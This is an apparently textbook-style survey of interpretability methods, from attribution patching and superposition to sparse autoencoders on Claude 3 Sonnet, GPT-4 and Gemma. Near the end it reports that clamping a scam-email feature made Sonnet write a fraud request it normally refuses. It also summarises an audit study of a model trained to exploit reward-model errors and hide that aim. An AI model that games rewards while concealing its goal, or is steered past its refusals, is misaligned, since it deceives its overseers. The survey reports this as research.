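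Attribution patching assumes that the metric *m* changes in a straight line with the activation *a*. If *m* = *a*² and the activation changes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8, but the slope at 1 is only 2, so the estimate is 2 · 2 = 4. Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the two values. Here the average slope is 4, which gives the correct effect of 8. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Hanna and colleagues with adding this step to attribution patching to make its circuits more faithful. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which uses the curvature as well as the slope. In the same example, the correction adds ½ · 2 · 2² = 4 to the original estimate, which also brings it to 8.

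### A common benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many methods but had usually tested them on different tasks with different measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. The main tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Final scoring uses a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains new names and objects.

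In the circuit track, a circuit's faithfulness is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* the full model and ∅ the model with every component replaced. The result is 1 if the circuit matches the model. Since a larger circuit can usually match it more easily, Mueller and colleagues measured the distance from 1 at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computed the area under this curve. Lower scores are better:

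| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
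| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse on Qwen than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain the gap. Both exact patching and its approximations measure each connection separately, so they can miss the effect of removing several together, as with GPT-2's backup heads.

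The second track tests whether a method can find and change one variable. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, whereas 30 + 47 does not. If researchers swap only the carry from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The benchmark compares DAS with selections of ordinary dimensions and of features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many components. These are the best results across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent of swaps with the predicted output:

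| Method | Position of the correct choice | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 91 | 65 | 83 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 73 | 58 | 80 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65 | 55 | 72 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 45 | 62 |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm being tested, while the sparse autoencoders were trained without it. Comparing sparse features with ordinary dimensions is fairer, since both are selected from a fixed set, and the sparse features did no better. No method found convincing evidence of a carry. Llama may add numbers another way or represent the carry non-linearly.

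*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuits. In the variable track, non-linear methods brought substantial gains. These gains may reflect real non-linear representations, but Sutter and colleagues' result means that a more flexible map's higher accuracy is not enough to show this.

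The indirect-object task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the mistakes of GPT-2 small, which answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly. The circuit for this task is now so well known that newer language models can describe it from memory. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 described the name movers and S-inhibition heads and listed individual heads, but credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood. Such recall complicates tests of AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent may report the circuit from its training data instead of finding it through experiments.

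## Superposition and the first sparse autoencoders, 2015–2023

Wang and colleagues' explanation of how GPT-2 small picks a name covers mostly attention heads and leaves the MLPs largely unexplained. MLPs are harder to explain because many of their neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such neuron in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

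A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each activation. Researchers study these directions instead of individual neurons. Unlike a probe, an SAE is trained without labels, so researchers do not have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. The underlying technique, sparse coding, came from neuroscience and image processing, and NLP researchers were applying it to word vectors by 2015.

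### Sparse codes for words

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, approximated each word vector *x* as *D a*. The columns of *D* are the directions in the dictionary, and *a* lists how much of each direction the word uses. They chose *D* and *a* to minimise, over all words,

‖*x* − *D a*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁

plus a small penalty on the size of *D*, without which *a* could shrink at no cost while *D* grew. The L1 norm ‖*a*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *a*. Because even a small entry adds to it, most entries end up at exactly zero. GloVe vectors with 300 entries became vectors with 3,000 entries, 91% of them zero.

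Faruqui and colleagues tested whether people could interpret the new dimensions by showing three judges sets of five words. In each set, four words ranked highest on one dimension and the fifth, the intruder, ranked low on it. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", for example, the intruder is "identity". The judges found the intruder 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test covered only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, so it is weak evidence about the typical dimension.

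Sparse codes can also separate the senses of a word. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. Each sense is weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they chose pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained new vectors. The invented words' vectors had a cosine similarity to the predicted averages of about 0.9 with ten pairs, and above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

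They then used sparse coding to express each ordinary word vector as a combination of at most five of about 2,000 directions. The five for "tie" lay near words for clothing ("trousers", "blouse"), league seasons, drawn matches ("goalless", "equaliser"), wiring and opera singers. The opera direction was a mistake, as a word's fifth direction often was. In another test, the program had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native English speakers did.

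In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended dictionary learning from word vectors to activations. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT. One direction in the dictionary separated "left" as a verb from other uses of the word. A classifier that used only this direction's value at layer 4 had an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech.

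Yun and colleagues objected to probes mainly because a probe can only confirm a structure that someone already has in mind. Their dictionary included directions for structures that linguists would hardly have thought to test, such as converted units, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". Among the 200 contexts that activated this direction most strongly at each layer, none fit the description at layer 6, but 95.5% did at layer 10. Yun and colleagues did not test whether BERT uses these directions.

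### More concepts than dimensions

Each of these dictionaries has more directions than the vectors have dimensions, which makes sense if a network can store more than one concept per dimension. At most *n* directions can be at right angles to each other in *n* dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use almost perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. Many concepts would then have to share each neuron, making neurons polysemantic.

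Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their synthetic input *x* has *n* numbers, each of which stands for the strength of one concept. A concept is absent (zero) with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The model compresses *x* into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and tries to rebuild it:

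*h* = *W x*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column *i* of *W* is the direction for concept *i*. The loss is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *I*<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>′)²

where *I*<sub>i</sub> is the importance of concept *i*.

The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. With *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, the two concepts have opposite directions, and *h* is simply *x*₁ − *x*₂:

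| Input | *h* | Output without ReLU | Output with ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) |

The ReLU removes the interference when only one of the two concepts is present, so the output is perfect. If both are present, they largely cancel, and the model loses most of the information about them.

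Whether sharing a dimension is worthwhile depends on how often the two concepts occur together. Suppose they are equally important and each is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. The average loss from sharing is *p*²/3. Giving the dimension to one concept and always outputting the average value for the other results in an average loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. If both concepts are always present (*p* = 1), the loss is 0.33 with sharing and 0.08 without. At *p* = 0.1, it is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without, about nine times as much. Sharing has the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7.

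Elhage and colleagues also found such sudden changes of strategy in trained models. With five concepts in two dimensions and no sparsity, the model stored the two most important concepts at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so each concept slightly activates its neighbours. The model learned a negative bias that filters this out. A purely linear version never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

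These are tiny networks whose inputs are sparse by design. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear which results carry over to real models, and they suspect that some of the geometry is specific to their setup.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, to prevent superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ log 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at log 2 ≈ 0.69. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence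 of superposition. Researchers challenged the superposition hypothesis again in 2026.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model does store concepts as overlapping directions, an SAE can try to recover them after training. For an activation *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>d</sub>) + *b*<sub>e</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

and its training minimises

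‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>

The first line is the encoder, which calculates how active each feature is. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction, a column of *W*<sub>d</sub>, by its activation and adds the results. Each direction has length 1, for the same reason that Faruqui and colleagues limited the size of *D*. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which needs no absolute values because the ReLU's output is never negative. The language model's own weights stay fixed during training. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes SAEs in essentially these terms, although variants for large models use other activation functions and penalties.

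Take activations with two entries and a dictionary of three directions, 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0),  *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose that the biases are zero and that the encoder's rows equal these directions. For the activation (2, 0), the SAE works as follows:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1.
2. The ReLU turns these into the feature activations (2, 0, 0).
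3. The decoder computes 2*d*₁ = (2, 0), which matches the original.

The L1 penalty matters because this solution is not unique. The three directions sum to zero, so the feature activations (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) also rebuild (2, 0) exactly. Their penalties are 5λ and 8λ, compared with 2λ for (2, 0, 0), so training favours the solution with one active feature.

The method works less well when several features are active at once. The activation 2*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ is about (1, 1.73), and the encoder gives (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their true strength. Other encoder weights could correct this pair, but no encoder of this form gets the strengths right for all three pairs.

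Some sparse coding algorithms are more powerful than an SAE, including the one Yun and colleagues used, which searches for the best code over many steps. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model's next layer could plausibly use any feature the encoder can extract.

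The L1 penalty also makes feature activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. In the example, with λ = 1 and only the first feature active, the loss is (2 − *f*₁)² + *f*₁. Its minimum is at *f*₁ = 1.5, not 2, so a fully trained SAE would reconstruct (2, 0) as (1.5, 0). In this simple case, the penalty lowers every feature activation by λ/2 and sets any below that amount to zero.

Another problem is dead features. When the ReLU outputs zero, no gradient passes through it, so a feature that is inactive on all the training data stays inactive. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for such features during training and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly.

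The equations build in two assumptions about the model. The first is that concepts correspond to directions. The decoder can only add directions together, so it has no simple way to represent a concept that does not correspond to one. The second, built in through the penalty, is that few features are active at a time. An SAE will produce a dictionary whether or not these assumptions hold. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

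### From synthetic data to language models

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error without having found the right directions. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested for this in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated synthetic activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, then compared each true direction with the most similar one in the SAE's dictionary.

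The SAE recovered the true directions well across a nearly tenfold range of penalties. When the penalty was too small, it reconstructed the data accurately but found the wrong directions. SAEs with up to eight times as many features as there were true directions still recovered nearly all of them.

The same method gave inconclusive results on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. The true directions in that model are unknown, so the researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes, which should agree if they are correct. The dictionaries often differed considerably. The report tentatively estimated that a model with 256 dimensions might store over 100,000 features, and warned that extracting features from the largest models could cost more than training those models. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the report, later regretted publishing the estimate because many readers took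 it too seriously. He strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training.

Sharkey then supervised a second project. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues reported much better results, using far less computation than training the language models had taken. They scored features by automated interpretation, in which a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it. The score measures how well the description predicts the feature's activations on other texts. SAE features scored higher than directions from comparable methods. They also let the researchers identify more precisely what was responsible for a given behaviour.

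Automated scoring makes it possible to check many features, but a feature may score well because it reflects a pattern in the text, even if the model has learned nothing about that pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality metrics for SAEs on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. An untrained model is therefore a useful baseline for SAEs, as it was for Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe.

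### A feature for Arabic script

In October 2023, shortly after the paper by Huben and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a closer study of a much smaller model, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on Arabic script. To measure how specific the feature is, the researchers scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training text overall. This requires no human judge, because Arabic characters occupy known ranges in the Unicode standard. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active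 and 98% when it is strongly active.

No single neuron matches the Arabic-script feature. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 texts that activated each neuron most and found Arabic in only one neuron's set, in a single example. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Anyone who studied the model neuron by neuron would probably have missed that it treats Arabic script separately.

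To test the feature's effect, they subtracted it from the MLP activations, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters but better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the continuations changed as expected for an Arabic-script feature. Radford and colleagues had steered their model in a similar way by fixing the sentiment neuron. The SAE's training uses only the activations, not the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

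As a further check, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random seed and trained a separate SAE on it. The closest feature in the second dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the original feature. A feature that arose by chance in one training run would be unlikely to reappear in another. However, both models were trained on the same dataset, so the match could partly reflect the text itself.

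The evidence is much stronger for this feature than for the dictionary as a whole. Bricken and colleagues say they picked the features for their detailed tests (Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as text) because these are easy to analyse. A feature for fantasy games, by contrast, has no simple formula to check it against. The team argues that the typical feature is also interpretable, but found no single metric for reliably judging whether an SAE is working. They relied instead on manual inspection, how often features were active, reconstruction error and tests with synthetic data.

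Using a one-layer model also limits the result. Its features affect the logits almost linearly, so the model is easy to analyse but also more likely than a deeper model to have linear features. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the work on multi-layer models as support.

### Feature splitting

The Arabic feature is inactive on some Arabic text, including several occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another feature is active instead. A third feature is active on the first of two tokens that together encode a single Arabic character. Groups of related features like these are common because of feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one.

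The SAE's loss can favour splitting even when the specific features have a lot in common. Suppose that one kind of Arabic text gives the activation (5, 1) and another gives (5, −1). Most of each activation is the shared part, (5, 0). With λ = 1, the lowest possible losses are as follows:

| Dictionary | Active features per text | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared direction, (1, 0) | 1 | 5.75 |
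| The shared direction plus (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 | 5.50 |
| One direction for each kind of text | 1 | 4.85 |

The second dictionary is arguably the most informative, because it shows what the two kinds of text share and how they differ. The third has the lowest loss because the L1 penalty is smaller for one long vector than for two perpendicular vectors that add up to it. A researcher who looked only at the third dictionary's features would see two separate concepts and no general feature for Arabic. Sharkey has similarly written that SAE features are probably too fine-grained and may not be the units that matter most to how the model works.

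Splitting may also explain why Conjecture's dictionaries of different sizes disagreed, though too little training could also be the reason. Splitting is a particular problem for enumerative safety, which Huben and colleagues call an ambitious dream. The aim is to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that it will never do something dangerous, such as deceive people. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of very different sizes on the same 512 neurons, and if features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, it is unclear which size would give the complete list.

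## Sparse autoencoders on production models, 2024–2026

The Arabic-script feature came from a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on much larger commercial models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. A few weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did the same for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

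### Dictionaries with millions of features

Both teams worked on the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. Templeton and colleagues chose it partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, which reduces the compute needed for training. They used the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the model | Halfway | Five sixths of the way |
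| Features | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | Up to 16 million |
| Active features per token | Under 300 on average | A fixed number, set in advance |
| Dead features | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% in the largest |

Both teams counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive on 10 million tokens. The largest Sonnet dictionary had only about 12 million live features. That dictionary was eight times as large as the middle one but had little more than four times as many live features. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures. They reduced this share by setting the encoder to the transpose of the decoder at the start of training and by adding a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

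The three Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The effect of this loss depends on how the model uses the missing part. Researchers measure it by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text.

The usual score for this test sets the loss with a zeroed residual stream at 0% and the normal loss at 100%. GPT-4's largest SAE, trained on 40 billion tokens, scored 98.2%. Zeroing the stream damages the model so badly, however, that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the loss were 2 normally and 12 with a zeroed stream, a score of 98.2% would still mean a loss of 2.18. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss, and found that it was 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Understanding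 every feature in this SAE would thus mean understanding a considerably weaker model than GPT-4.

### What more features buy

For both models, the SAE's loss fell roughly as a power law as training compute increased. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. On Sonnet, the best way to use more compute was to increase both, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train to convergence grew as about *n*<sup>0.65</sup>, where *n* is the number of features, so doubling the features took about 57% more tokens.

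Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of GPT-4's SAEs, with *k* as the number of active features per token:

*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log *k* − 0.017 log *n* − 0.042 log *k* log *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log *k*)

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. With *k* = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term, which equals 0.20 here, does not depend on *n*, so if the formula holds for larger dictionaries, a fifth of the variance will remain unexplained however many features one adds. Gao and colleagues had not expected this lower limit, and suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse dictionary cannot capture. Larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

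Dictionaries with more live features tend to capture rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked for features that corresponded to single chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have one if the word's frequency in the training text was above a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A combination of features can still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

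These results count against enumerative safety, the hope of listing everything a model represents. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. Finding the rest in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet.

### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

One of the 34 million features in the largest Sonnet SAE is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

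To test the feature's effect, they fixed it at a chosen value while the model ran, which they call clamping. If *f* is the feature's current activation, *d* its direction and *c* the chosen value, the new residual stream is

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *f*) *d*

The formula starts from the original stream *h* rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. Otherwise, the experiment would mix the feature's effect with the damage from a poor reconstruction.

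Sonnet claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature was set to ten times its highest observed value. Anthropic put this version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it advised a user to spend $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The company stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it.

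The experiment is good evidence that the direction has the effect its label predicts, because Templeton and colleagues chose the label from texts that activate the feature, then tested it on prompts that do not mention the bridge. But they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so the result is weak evidence of what it does in ordinary use. Such a large change can also affect the output through a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the three-value network that illustrates Makelov and colleagues' illusion. The feature was also a vivid example picked from millions, so it does not show that the typical feature is as clear.

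Other experiments in the same paper come closer to showing how Sonnet normally gets its answers, because they remove something the model was already using instead of adding something foreign. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The largest effects came from a feature for needing to be alone and one for sadness. Some of the most active features, such as one for the "be" in "want to be", had little to do with the answer.

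"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) tested several possible labels for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. The feature could have been detecting Python errors or typing errors, but it also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme and to a division by zero, and it did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence. Raising the feature's activation on correct code made the model output a false error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output that correct code would have given.

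Some features concerned deception, flattery, power-seeking and biological weapons. Clamping a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum activation made Sonnet write a fraudulent request for money that it would normally refuse to write. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because a model trained on text about lying will represent lying whether or not it lies. They think it is more important to learn when these features become active.

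### Five design changes

Sonnet's SAEs still used the L1 penalty, and Templeton and colleagues believed that the resulting shrinkage significantly harmed their results. Most later designs replace the penalty or change the rule that decides which features are active:

| Design | Change | Main fault it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated | One calculation decides whether a feature is active, another how strongly | Shrinkage |
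| TopK | Keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and drops the penalty | Shrinkage, and the need to tune λ |
| JumpReLU | Sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold | Shrinkage and weak, spurious activations |
| BatchTopK | Shares the budget of active features across many tokens | The same number of features for simple and complex tokens |
| Matryoshka | Makes small parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own | General features that split or develop gaps |

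To compare the selection rules, suppose that an encoder gives four features the following values on two tokens:

| Rule | Token A: 5, 3, 2, 0.2 | Token B: 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | Keeps all four | Keeps all four |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 5, 3 | 4, 0.5 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 5, 3, 2 | 4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 4 |

TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, so it can discard a strong feature on one token while keeping a weak one on another. Gao and colleagues, who used TopK on GPT-4, acknowledge that a fixed number is probably not ideal. BatchTopK avoids this problem by keeping the largest values across all tokens in a batch. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold, since otherwise a token's features would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. JumpReLU learns its thresholds during training. This requires approximating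 the gradient, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the output unchanged, which makes the true gradient zero.

Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK prevents shrinkage. They kept the decoder and the choice of active features fixed, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, these were on average higher than the strengths the encoder had produced, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. But correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must also choose better features or directions. TopK balanced sparsity and reconstruction better than the other designs they compared, including gated SAEs. However, its features fitted the chosen *k* too closely, and reconstruction got worse when many more features were used than in training.

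Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address a problem called absorption, where a specific feature activates instead of a general one on some inputs that fit both. The incentive that splits features can also cause absorption, which may be why the Arabic feature did not activate on the prefix "al-". Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss these cases.

A Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

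loss = Σ<sub>m</sub> ‖*x* − *x̂*<sub>m</sub>‖²

where *x̂*<sub>m</sub> uses only the first *m* features. Take again the two kinds of Arabic text with the activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), in equal numbers. If the smallest dictionary has one feature, the shared direction (1, 0) gives an average squared error of 1. A direction specialised for either kind of text would reconstruct that kind perfectly but give an average error of about 1.9. The first feature therefore learns what the two have in common, and later features can add the difference.

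It is hard to say which sparse autoencoder design is best. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and cautions against ranking designs by reconstruction alone. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but when researchers compared it with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B by measuring the damage to the model's predictions, the results were mixed. Settings can matter as much as the design. In one test with 128 known directions, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features but only 23.4% with 50.

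### How features get their labels

People can't read the texts behind 34 million features, so language models write most of the labels. The models then score each label by using it alone to predict the feature's activations on new passages. OpenAI introduced this method for neurons in 2023. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both steps and found that 100 randomly chosen Sonnet features were on average significantly more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen neurons.

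In a simpler test, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 passages that activated a feature and rate how well each fitted the feature's label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others chosen for their clear meanings, the strongest activations almost always fitted the label, while weak activations fitted it less well. The test measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but a safety monitor would also need the feature to be active whenever the concept is present. They had difficulty testing this at scale because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

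A label can also score well because it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" got a high score. If the feature is active on 20 tokens and "stop" occurs 200 times, including all 20, the label's recall is 100% because it covers every activation, but its precision is only 10% because it is wrong about the other 180 tokens. The label still scores well because the OpenAI score depends mostly on recall. The error gets worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

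Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a method that describes features as short word patterns with gaps. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. They then replaced the real feature activations in GPT-2 small with those the patterns predicted, decoded them and ran the rest of the model. The resulting predictions were better than those of a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. The test is demanding because a bad description or a missing feature makes the predictions worse, but the patterns cannot describe anything abstract.

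Gao and colleagues concede that many randomly chosen activations of their GPT-4 features did not yet fit a single clear meaning. A list of a feature's strongest examples can hide this. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat selected examples alone as weak evidence for a feature's label. Stronger evidence comes from testing the label on passages chosen to be confusingly similar, and from checking that it does not fit other features equally well.

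### Open dictionaries

Outsiders could not repeat the Sonnet experiments because Anthropic kept the model's weights private. It also did not publish the model's size. OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a website for viewing GPT-4's features, but not GPT-4 itself.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in mid-2024, made large-scale work possible without access to a company's private models. It contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B version. The feature total counts many concepts more than once, because SAEs on neighbouring layers find similar features.

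Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Besides SAEs trained with the Matryoshka method, it includes transcoders, which reproduce what an MLP layer computes. Google put its total size at over a trillion parameters. It also covers the chat-tuned versions of the models, which are more useful for studying refusals and other behaviour that appears only in conversation.

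### From studying a model to deciding about it

Claude 3 Sonnet was in commercial use when Templeton and colleagues studied it, but their SAEs were not used in the service except in the one-day demonstration. The SAEs' training data also contained no conversations in the format that Sonnet's users see. Training an SAE on a deployed model is therefore different from using one to help decide whether a model is safe to release, or to check its activations while people use it.

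*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested SAEs in a safety investigation at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using SAE features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim. The fourth team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so comparing it with the others cannot show how much the SAEs contributed. The results do show that SAEs can provide useful leads when investigators know that something is wrong and can check their suspicions in the data.

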